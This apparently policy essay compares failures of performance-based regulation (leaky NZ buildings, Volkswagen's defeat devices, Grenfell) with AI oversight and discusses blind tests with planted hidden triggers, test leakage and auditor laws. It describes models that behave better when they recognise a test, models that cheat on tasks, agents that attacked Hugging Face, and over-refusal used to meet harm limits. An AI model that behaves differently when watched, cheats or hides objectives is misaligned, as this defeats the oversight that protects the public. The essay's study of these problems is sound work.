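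Estimates of the loss grew from hundreds of millions of dollars to tens of billions. In 2002 Hunn and colleagues guessed that repairing a decade's worth of affected apartments might cost NZ$120 million to NZ$240 million. In 2009 the accounting firm PwC put the cost for all affected homes at NZ$11.3 billion, assuming there were 42,000 of them, though there could have been between 22,000 and 89,000. The writer Peter Dyer based his figure of $47 billion on an unreleased government report, according to 1News' *Rottenomics author says leaky buildings saga has cost New Zealand $47 billion* (2019). These estimates cover different things, but they show how little anyone knew about the outcome nearly ten years after the code took effect.

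None of them measures the harm done by switching to a performance-based code. Layton points out that this would require comparing what happened with what would have happened under the old rules, including any savings that builders would have missed. He doesn't rule out that the reform did more good than harm.

May (2004) notes in *Performance-Based Regulation and Regulatory Regimes* that similar cladding leaked in Vancouver and parts of the United States, where the rules were more prescriptive. Vancouver suspended most use of one such cladding system in 1996, whereas in New Zealand the problem grew into a national crisis. May mostly blames the system around the standard. Certifiers were poorly trained, and developers could choose both where to build and who would check the work, which led to a race to the bottom. Zuccollo and Hensen (2012) also question the common view that performance-based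 law caused the failure, in *Weathertight buildings*.

The government's own guidance further supports May's view. It listed sealants as an acceptable way of waterproofing joints, and builders widely treated this as enough. The listed method worked as a safe harbour, but joints sealed this way also leaked, and Hunn and colleagues saw much of the resulting damage.

*Building report 'sobering' says Minister* (Scoop, 2002) reports that the responsible minister was reassured by the inquiry's finding that no building that complied with the code had yet leaked. He concluded that the problem lay less in the code than in deciding whether buildings met it. But if officials treat every leak as proof that a building did not comply, they will never find a compliant building that leaks, however bad the code is.

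Hunn and colleagues recommended both more detailed approved methods and a national performance standard for keeping water out. A 2004 law required councils to have their skills and procedures accredited before they could approve buildings. These changes have not fully stopped leaks, which BRANZ's *Industry perceptions of weathertightness failure in residential construction* (2020) describes as a persistent problem in new homes.

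### Volkswagen's emissions software

American limits on car emissions had a problem even though they were specific. The rule set a maximum amount of pollution, and a laboratory test determined whether a car met it. The law also banned "defeat devices", which make emissions controls work differently outside the test.

Volkswagen programmed its diesel cars to detect when they were connected to laboratory equipment. Resources' *Measuring Fuel Economy and Emissions* explains that some of the engines could not meet the emissions limit without losing performance. Coglianese and Nash, in *The Challenges of Performance-Based Regulation*, report that the cars passed in the laboratory but on the road emitted more than 40 times the permitted amount. This went on for nearly seven years and led to a $14.7 billion judgment against the company.

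The regulator, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), already had reason to expect this. In the 1990s it tested truck engines at more than a dozen combinations of speed and turning force, then averaged the results. Manufacturers built engines that passed the test but switched to a more polluting mode after some time on the open road. Coglianese and Nash report that these engines emitted more than a million tons of excess nitrogen oxides, which may have contributed to over 4,100 early deaths. The manufacturers denied using defeat devices and settled in 1998 for $83 million.

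Regulators needed to measure Volkswagen's emissions in ordinary driving. A stricter limit or a clearer ban would not have stopped the company. The Regulatory Review's *What Volkswagen Reveals about the Limits of Performance-Based Regulation* reports that regulators discovered the problem only after a small non-profit group paid a university researcher to test two of the cars on the road. In 2017 the European Union began to require road tests with portable equipment for new types of car, a change it was already preparing before the scandal.

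Manufacturers can also produce a bad result without cheating. The first American air bags had to protect crash-test dummies the size of an average man. They did, but they inflated with a force that killed children and small adults in minor accidents. The Regulatory Review's *On the Pitfalls of Performance Standards* describes medicine bottles that had to be difficult for children to open. Some adults left the bottles open because they found them difficult too, which increased the risk of poisoning. Regulators eventually added smaller dummies to the air bag test and required bottles that adults could open. An AI developer could similarly meet a limit on harmful answers by making its model refuse many harmless requests.

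### The cladding on Grenfell Tower

A fire at Grenfell Tower, a London block of flats, killed 72 people in June 2017. English building regulations required outer walls to "adequately resist the spread of fire", but left the meaning of "adequately" to official guidance and tests. One of the accepted ratings, Class 0, came from small-scale tests of how a material's surface reacts to fire. The rating was a poor guide to how a whole wall, with its panels, insulation and air gaps, would burn.

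The Grenfell Tower Inquiry's final report, published in 2024, found that a large-scale test in 2001 had given the government a clear warning. Panels with the same kind of plastic core as those later used on the tower burned violently in the test. The government kept the results confidential and did not tighten its guidance.

Manufacturers also misled their customers about tests. A company could test a full-size section of wall instead of relying on the small tests. According to the Inquiry, Celotex, which made most of the tower's insulation, placed fire-resisting boards in its test wall and then obtained a report that did not mention them. Arconic, which made the outer panels, had test results showing that the panels burned dangerously when folded into the shape used at Grenfell, but concealed the extent of the danger. The council's building inspectors failed to make sure the design complied.

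In 2018 the government banned combustible materials in the outer walls of new blocks of flats over 18 metres tall. This was a sensible return to prescription. Participants in the workshop that Coglianese and colleagues describe thought that prescriptive standards might be preferable where the risk is high and existing technology is known to work. Builders can buy cladding that does not burn, and an inspector can check that they used it. AI developers have no equivalent, because nobody knows how to build a large model in a way that reliably prevents concealed objectives.

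### Different failures need different repairs

Coglianese (2017), in *The Limits of Performance-Based Regulation*, warns that performance-based rules can work poorly when regulators cannot adequately define, measure or monitor performance. Solving one of these problems may not help with another.

| What went wrong | Remedy | A case that this remedy would not have fixed | AI counterpart |
|---|---|---|---|
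| Vague standard | State a criterion and a test | Volkswagen broke a precise limit | A duty to carry out an "adequate" inspection |
| Gamed test | Vary the test and measure in ordinary use | New Zealand's officials mostly relied on paperwork | A model that behaves well only when it recognises a test |
| Weak enforcement | Require checks by trained and independent inspectors | The first air bags passed the required test | An agency that accepts a developer's results without checking them |

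Making a vague standard precise is politically as well as technically difficult. May cites a survey in which only 20% of American officials who had helped write building codes were comfortable stating a number for acceptable deaths. A legislator who requires inspectors to find 90% of hidden triggers has to defend letting them miss one in ten. A legislator who writes "adequate" instead avoids that argument, but each inspector then has to decide privately what is adequate, as happened with damp walls.

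Varying the test makes it harder to game. But if every developer faces different secret prompts, the results are less comparable, and a developer that fails may complain that its test was harder. Regulators could use a fixed public test to compare developers and a changing secret one to decide who passes.

Stronger enforcement also has a drawback. A participant in the same workshop said that monitoring each firm's performance might involve the government so deeply that it would be "essentially running everything again". A single check at release is not enough either, because a developer may give a model new tools or train it further after its inspection, just as a building's use may change after its fire assessment.

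Precise definitions matter even when a test produces numbers. METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, estimates the length of task that a model can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Its June 2026 estimates for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol ranged from 11.3 hours to over 270 hours, depending on how METR scored attempts in which the model cheated. If a law imposed extra duties on models that could complete 40-hour tasks, the same test results could put this model well below or far above that threshold, depending on the scoring method.

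How to score cheating is partly a matter of definition, which a regulator could settle before the test. Cheating should count as failure if the law is meant to ensure honest competence, but a successful cheat is relevant evidence if the law is meant to cover whatever a model might achieve by any means. The regulator would still have to detect the cheating, so someone must read or monitor what the model did as well as check its final answers.

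### Models that recognise a test

Volkswagen's software had to recognise when a car was being tested in a laboratory, and a language model may also be able to tell when it is being tested. Test prompts often look artificial. For example, they may describe a fictional company or give the model an unusually convenient chance to misbehave. If a model behaves better when it recognises such signs, its test score overstates how well it behaves in use.

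In 2025 Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deceptive behaviour, and OpenAI trained models not to take covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule. The models took far fewer covert actions after the training. However, their written reasoning also mentioned more often that they might be in a test, and the researchers found evidence that this awareness reduced covert actions. Part of the improvement may therefore have come from better recognition of tests, and the experiment could not show how much of the improvement would remain in ordinary use.

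The rule of three shows how much this matters. If a model recognises a share *r* of the test prompts and always behaves well on those, only *n*(1 − *r*) prompts provide any evidence about its ordinary behaviour. The limit on its failure rate becomes

*p* ≈ 3 / [*n*(1 − *r*)].

If a model recognises 90% of 10,000 test prompts as tests, a result with no failures provides useful evidence from only the other 1,000. The failure rate could still be as high as 0.3%, or 30,000 failures in ten million requests. This assumes that the unrecognised prompts are otherwise typical, which they may not be. A test of something dramatic, such as a chance to escape human control, is probably easier to recognise than a routine coding task, so there would be the least evidence about the behaviour that matters most.

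The comparison with Volkswagen does not extend to intent. The company's engineers wrote software to deceive the regulator, but a model may learn to recognise tests without anyone wanting it to, because its training included descriptions of AI evaluations or rewarded good behaviour in situations that looked like tests. A manufacturer can obey a ban on defeat devices by not installing one, but the same ban would give an honest AI developer little guidance, because the developer may not know what its model has learned.

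A large fine for deliberate deception should deter a car company that knows what its software does. In AI, the same fine would apply to a developer that trained its model to pass the regulator's test, but not to one that avoided finding out whether its model recognised the test. A duty to check whether the model recognises the test, and to report the result, would apply to both.

A developer could compare the model's behaviour in tests with its behaviour on similar requests from real users, or rewrite artificial prompts until they resemble real ones. Interpretability researchers might also be able to find the activations that represent "this is a test", suppress them, and see whether the model behaves worse. They would have to confirm that they had suppressed only the model's recognition of the test, since interfering with activations can damage a model in other ways. If the developer trained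 the model against a detector of this recognition, the model could learn to hide it, which would spoil the measure.

Road testing revealed Volkswagen's emissions because any ordinary drive produced them. The closest equivalent for an AI model is monitoring in real use, but a dangerous act may be so rare that monitoring finds nothing for months. Regulators cannot safely give a model a real opportunity to cause a catastrophe, so they may have to choose between monitoring real use, where almost nothing dangerous happens, and running artificial tests that the model can detect.

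### Whether plans are easier to judge

Coglianese and Lazer's test tends to favour management-based rules where results are hard to measure. But a regulator that can't tell whether an inspection works may also be unable to tell whether a plan for one is any good.

American meat regulators had this problem after 1997, when they began to check plants' own plans for preventing contamination. May reports that many inspectors lacked the training in microbiology to assess those plans, and that some were unsure whether they were supposed to approve a plan or only verify that the plant followed it. One ConAgra beef plant had repeated problems from January 2001, but inspectors did not act. In summer 2002 the company recalled 19 million pounds of meat linked to an outbreak of *E. coli*. Planning rules have a better record in some industries, but this case shows that faults can continue for a long time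 even when officials visit regularly.

Those regulators also had a partial measure of the outcome. Government laboratories tested meat for *Salmonella*, and plants had to meet an enforceable standard. For *E. coli*, the science did not yet support such a standard, so officials mainly monitored whether plants carried out their own tests. AI regulation would start closer to the *E. coli* case, because an official could confirm that a developer had run its probe but would not know what score was safe.

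Defenders of planning rules can reasonably reply that faults in a process usually become visible before they cause a disaster. May quotes Richard Meserve, then chairman of the NRC, who argued that a plant with a poor safety culture will keep having problems, which will show up in performance indicators or routine inspections. The indicators include unplanned reactor shutdowns and how long safety systems are out of service. Regulators can act on them without waiting for a meltdown.

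An AI regulator could look for similar signs. An auditor might find that staff skipped an inspection to meet a release date, that half of the alarms were never investigated, or that the developer did not revise its plan after missing a failure. The auditor could make these findings within months, without knowing how many released models have concealed objectives.

The reply addresses negligence much better than ignorance, because a team that diligently carries out a useless inspection still leaves perfect records. Leaks and blind trials, not audits of paperwork, revealed the weakness of early ultrasonic inspection. Nuclear regulators also know why a pump's condition matters, because they understand how its failure can lead to an accident. But nobody has established which early signs, if any, precede serious harm from an AI model.

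This kind of oversight also takes a lot of staff time. The NRC's inspectors spent about 5,000 hours a year on routine checks of a typical two-reactor plant. Even so, when the NRC shifted its focus to the greatest risks, 60% of the staff who answered questions about the change thought it would reduce safety margins.

A planning rule is easier to enforce if it produces measurements as it goes. These can come from blind drills with planted failures, or from a gradual release in which each stage of monitored use provides evidence for the next. By the rule of three, if a model has handled *n* requests without a failure, its failure rate is probably below 3/*n*. If the next stage has ten times as many requests, of the same kinds, it could then produce up to about 30 failures. That may be acceptable for faulty code that someone can correct, but not for failures that could kill thousands of people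 or that nobody would notice.

*Enhancing Performance-Based Regulation*, a thesis on New Zealand's building controls, argues that it is not always possible to measure how a new technology will perform in every circumstance, so a performance-based system needs new institutions to decide what to allow when the evidence is incomplete. It also argues that returning to traditional institutions would restrict innovation because they are inherently conservative. The people deciding what to allow would need technical knowledge and the ability to judge how much uncertainty is acceptable.

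## Who would set the tests and check the results

Whoever checks whether developers obey a rule on interpretability needs different levels of skill, computing power, access and independence depending on the kind of rule.

| What the checker needs | Named technique | Detection test | Plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skill | Reading logs and rerunning a script | Planting failures that are realistic and really work | Judging methods that the developer may have invented |
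| Computing power | One run of the technique at most | Enough to train perhaps 200 models | Little, unless the reviewer repeats the developer's tests |
| Access | Logs, plus activations for a rerun | Weights of a model like the developer's | Staff and results, plus activations to check the claims |
| Independence | Useful, but anyone can repeat the check | Essential, because one leak can spoil the test | Essential, because a lenient opinion is hard to prove wrong |

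Qualified people are scarce. Hatheway (2026), in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, writes that most researchers who could evaluate the largest models work for the companies building them. The shortage is a bigger problem for planning rules than for detection tests, because one team of examiners could test the whole industry, while every company's plan is different and needs its own expert review.

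Checkers may also depend on developers for computing power and for the models they use to investigate. METR investigated how OpenAI's agents came to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July 2026. The Next Web's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026) reports that the investigation used about $400,000 worth of access to an OpenAI model, which OpenAI provided free. The model was from the same family as one involved in the attack.

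### Keeping the test models secret

The most realistic way to test a developer's inspectors is to plant failures in copies of the developer's own model. But the developer will not want to send the model's weights, which are among its most valuable secrets, to an outside laboratory. If the examiner works on the developer's computers instead, the developer's staff might find out which copies are defective. Using an openly released model, as Sheshadri and colleagues did, avoids both problems, but a pass would then be weaker evidence that the inspectors can find failures in the developer's own models, which may have a different design.

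Test models are harder to keep secret when inspectors use interpretability methods. The examiner can keep a model on a private computer if inspectors only question it, but inspectors who train probes or sparse autoencoders need its activations and often its weights. If they take a copy away, they can study it for months and pass on what they learn. The examiner must therefore either make them work on machines they can't copy anything from or use each set of test models only once.

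The examiner has to prepare the sound models as carefully as the defective ones. Suppose an examiner trains 29 copies of a developer's model to have hidden triggers and leaves 59 copies untouched. The developer can subtract the original model's weights from each copy's weights, and the difference will be exactly zero for the 59 untouched copies. The developer would get a perfect score without identifying any of the triggers. To prevent this, the examiner has to give the sound copies a similar amount of additional training on harmless material.

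### California's auditors

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed two laws on AI auditors in September 2026. Under the first, *SB 813* (GovBuddy, 2026), a state agency will designate "independent verification organizations" with expertise in assessing AI risks. Each organization that applies proposes its own benchmarks and methods. An earlier version of the bill would have had a public commission write the standards, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis.

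The developer chooses the verifier and may pay it at market rates, as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result. SB 813 doesn't require developers to hire a verifier, and it gives verifiers no right to see a model's weights or activations. It does give developers an incentive to hire one, because in a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, an audit that followed the identified standards is "relevant to, but not conclusive of," the case. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* suggests courts may treat such an audit as a mitigating factor, though it calls the phrase unclear.

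Under the second law, AB 1405, only registered auditors may carry out a "covered AI audit" from January 2029. Such an audit examines the controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law, a definition that fits a review of a plan better than a search for hidden triggers. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) gives the text and its earlier versions. Auditors may not judge their own work or assign anyone who had a material role in the subject of the audit at the company during the previous 12 months. An earlier version also barred auditors from taking a job with the company for 12 months after an audit. The final law bars individual auditors from seeking or accepting such a job only while they are taking part in the audit, which is weak protection in a field where the companies employ most of the experts.

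Two provisions of AB 1405 would help people judge the quality of an inspection. Auditors must tell the state the basis for any claims about the accuracy of their procedures. An auditor that claimed to find 90% of hidden triggers would have to describe its evidence, but one that made no accuracy claims would not. The audit report must also list important gaps in the auditor's access, but the auditor gives this report to the company.

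A verifier could offer a blind detection test under these laws, but only to a developer that volunteered, paid for the test and gave the verifier access, so a verifier with a difficult test might find few customers.

The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed both laws. It argued that California was creating its own standards while national and international ones were still developing, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). Separate state schemes for blind tests would duplicate costs, but a leak from one state's collection of test models would not spoil another's.

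In *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), California Governor Newsom moved the deadline for the verifier criteria up to May 2027 and the deadline for the register of auditors up to December 2027. He also asked for advice on stricter rules, and the resulting recommendations came out in November 2026. According to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, large developers would have to meet state standards, and licensed verifiers would turn those standards into testing procedures. The verifiers would get sufficient access to the models and give regulators their unredacted findings.

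The recommendations also say the state should consider assigning evaluations itself, instead of letting companies hire their own auditors, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026). Rif Saurous of METR had told a state senate hearing that auditors were "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the companies so that the work would continue. If the state assigned the evaluations, auditors would face much less of that pressure, even if the companies still paid them.

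None of this is law yet. Newsroom America's *Leaders Back Newsom's AI Safety Framework as Becerra Vows Action in January* (2026) reports that the incoming governor, Xavier Becerra, promised to move quickly on legislation after taking office in January 2027. The state will also need money. The California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405* (2025) gives an official estimate of $5 million to $10 million a year for running an early version of the auditor scheme, which involved no test models.

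### Illinois, the EU and the companies' own promises

Illinois's SB 315 requires annual audits from 2028, whereas California gives developers the option of avoiding an audit altogether. An annual audit is better suited to checking a developer's plan than individual models, because a developer may release several models between audits. Mandatory audits also do not guarantee a blind test, since an auditor can confirm that a developer followed its own procedures without knowing how many triggers those procedures miss.

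The EU has given a public body the strongest powers. Since August 2026 the AI Office has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. Under Article 92 the office may evaluate a model to investigate systemic risks, or to judge compliance when the developer's documents are not enough. The Commission may appoint independent experts and request access to the model through a programming interface or other technical means, including source code. A developer that refuses can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

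The AI Office could therefore search a model for hidden triggers. It is less clear whether the Office could make a developer's inspectors take a blind test, because Article 92 covers evaluations of the model, and a blind test evaluates the inspection. The Office might argue that it needs to know how often a signatory's evaluations miss a planted failure to judge whether they are state of the art, as the Code of Practice requires.

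The American federal government has so far relied on promises. On 29 September 2026 President Trump and six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that no court can enforce. According to the Associated Press, it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee.

Earlier that month, in the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei had committed Anthropic to embedding outside evaluators in the company. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, pledged to match this. An embedded evaluator is in some ways the best placed person to run a blind test, because the developer doesn't have to send its weights outside the company. But the evaluator is also there at the developer's invitation. Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) reports that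 Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the legislator who wrote AB 1405, sees a possible conflict of interest in evaluators' contracts with the companies they assess. Working beside the developer's staff every day could make any conflict worse.

| Scheme | Who chooses and pays the checker | What the checker may see | Could it run a blind detection test? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's 2026 laws | The developer | What the developer agrees to show | Yes, if the developer volunteers |
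| California's November proposals | The state licenses and might assign; developers pay fees | The model, to a "sufficient" degree | Yes, if the state's standards call for one |
| Illinois's SB 315 | An annual audit duty does not by itself settle this | Depends on the terms of the audit | Only if the audit extends to testing the inspectors |
| EU AI Office | The Commission appoints the experts, and presumably pays them | The model and its source code, on request | It can search a model; testing the inspectors is doubtful |
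| White House accord | Presumably the company | Presumably what the company allows | Only with the company's consent |
| Embedded evaluators | Presumably the company | Potentially a great deal | Yes in practice, while the company cooperates |

### Regulatory markets

California's November proposals resemble an older idea. In *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2019), Jack Clark, who later co-founded Anthropic, and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield proposed that governments set the results they want and license private regulators to achieve them. Every AI company covered would have to hire a licensed regulator, which would devise the technical rules and tests. The regulators would compete for clients, which would give them a reason to find better and cheaper methods. The government would monitor their results and could revoke their licences. Hadfield was among the experts who advised on California's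 proposals, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026).

For interpretability, the government might require that inspections find 90% of hidden triggers. One private regulator might order its clients to use a certain probe, while another might rely on automated questioning. The government's rule would be performance-based for the private regulators, but a developer could still face a prescriptive rule from the one it hired. If the probe became outdated, the private regulator could change its rule without waiting for a legislature.

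One objection to private regulators is that developers will shop for a lenient one. New Zealand's builders could choose who checked their work, and May blamed this for a race to the bottom. Shopping would be a problem even if every regulator were honest, because a developer could take a poor method to ten of them and have ten chances to pass by luck, just as if it had retaken one test ten times. At a minimum, developers should have to report every regulator they approached and every test they failed.

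Clark and Hadfield rely on the licence to keep private regulators strict. This works only if the government can tell a strict regulator from a lenient one, and it may have turned to private regulators because it lacks that expertise. However, judging the regulators is easier than regulating the developers directly. Officials could commission an inspection method they knew to be poor, submit it to each private regulator under a false name, and see which ones approved it. They would need only a small collection of test models to establish how poor the method was.

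Alternatively, the state could assign private regulators to developers, as California is considering. Developers could then no longer shop around for a regulator, but private regulators would also stop competing for clients, which was supposed to produce better methods. The state could preserve some competition by assigning more work to the regulators that detect more failures in its own blind tests. It would have to run these tests regularly and maintain the test models.

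### How a test wears out

Setting a fair test can take a lot of work. SWE-bench Verified, a well-known test of programming ability, consists of 500 problems from real software projects. An AI model reads the description of a fault and changes the code, and automatic tests check whether the change works. OpenAI released this version in 2024, after software developers had screened the problems to remove unfair ones.

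In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 coding benchmark problems that models often failed. At least 82 of them (59.4%) had flawed tests that rejected correct solutions. OpenAI also found that frontier models had seen some of the benchmark's problems in training, and said the benchmark was no longer a good measure of coding ability.

OpenAI had picked out the problems most likely to be faulty, so 59.4% is not an estimate for the whole set. But even if the other 362 problems were perfect, the 82 bad ones would be 16.4% of the total, and a model that solved every problem correctly could score as low as 83.6%. Exposure to the problems in training can raise scores instead, because a model can remember a solution without having the skill to find it. Correcting a score for both errors requires knowing how large each one is.

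Detection tests could have both faults. The equivalent of a flawed test is a planted trigger that doesn't work, so that an inspector who correctly reports nothing gets marked wrong. If each planted trigger has a 5% chance of being a dud, the chance that all 29 in a test work is

0.95²⁹ ≈ 0.23.

A perfect inspection would then fail about three times in four on a test that allowed no misses. The examiner can prevent most of these failures by typing each trigger into its model and checking the response, but there is no such simple check for a concealed objective.

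Leaked test answers are the equivalent of exposure in training. If a developer has learned the answers for 14 of the 29 defective models, its inspectors need to find only the other 15. A method with a true detection rate of 90% then passes 21% of the time (0.9¹⁵) instead of 5% (0.9²⁹).

Examiners can limit the damage from leaks by replacing some of the models after each round. If a developer finds 95% of the failures in old models but only 60% in new ones made by the same methods, the old models have probably leaked. Examiners should publish the retired models, because secrecy also makes mistakes harder to find. Anyone could study SWE-bench Verified, yet serious flaws remained in it after expert screening. Fewer people would see a secret collection of test models, so its flaws might go unnoticed even longer.

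### Secrecy and appeals

A developer that fails a legal test may have to delay a product worth billions of dollars, so it will want to know why it failed. The law can keep the test models secret, but developers need to know the failure types, the pass mark and the scoring rules in advance. Otherwise they can't prepare for the test or show that an official applied it wrongly. Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done*, by a former White House staffer, describes how the federal government restricted the release of new models from Anthropic and OpenAI in 2026 over security fears. Neither the companies nor, it seemed, the government knew what a developer had to do to get approval.

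The law must also specify who hears appeals. If a developer's staff could examine every model they got wrong, each failed test would expose part of the collection, and a developer might appeal just to see the answers. A small panel of independent experts could examine the disputed models instead and publish its decision without the details. SB 813 contains a similar compromise for verifiers' annual reports. A verifier may redact material to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity or public safety, but must describe and justify each redaction and keep the full version for five years.

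If the panel finds that a test model was a dud, the examiner should replace it and test the inspectors on the new one. Dropping the dud and declaring a pass would leave too few models to support the claimed detection rate. Appeals would be especially common under a rule that allows no misses, because a single dud can make the inspectors fail.

Disputes over false alarms would be harder to settle. Suppose the inspectors report a concealed objective in a model the examiner had listed as sound. The examiner knows only that nobody planted an objective in it. The model began as a copy of a real model, which may have had a natural defect that its developer never found, so the panel might be unable to tell whether the inspectors were right. The examiner should leave that model out of the score, and the developer should investigate the original.
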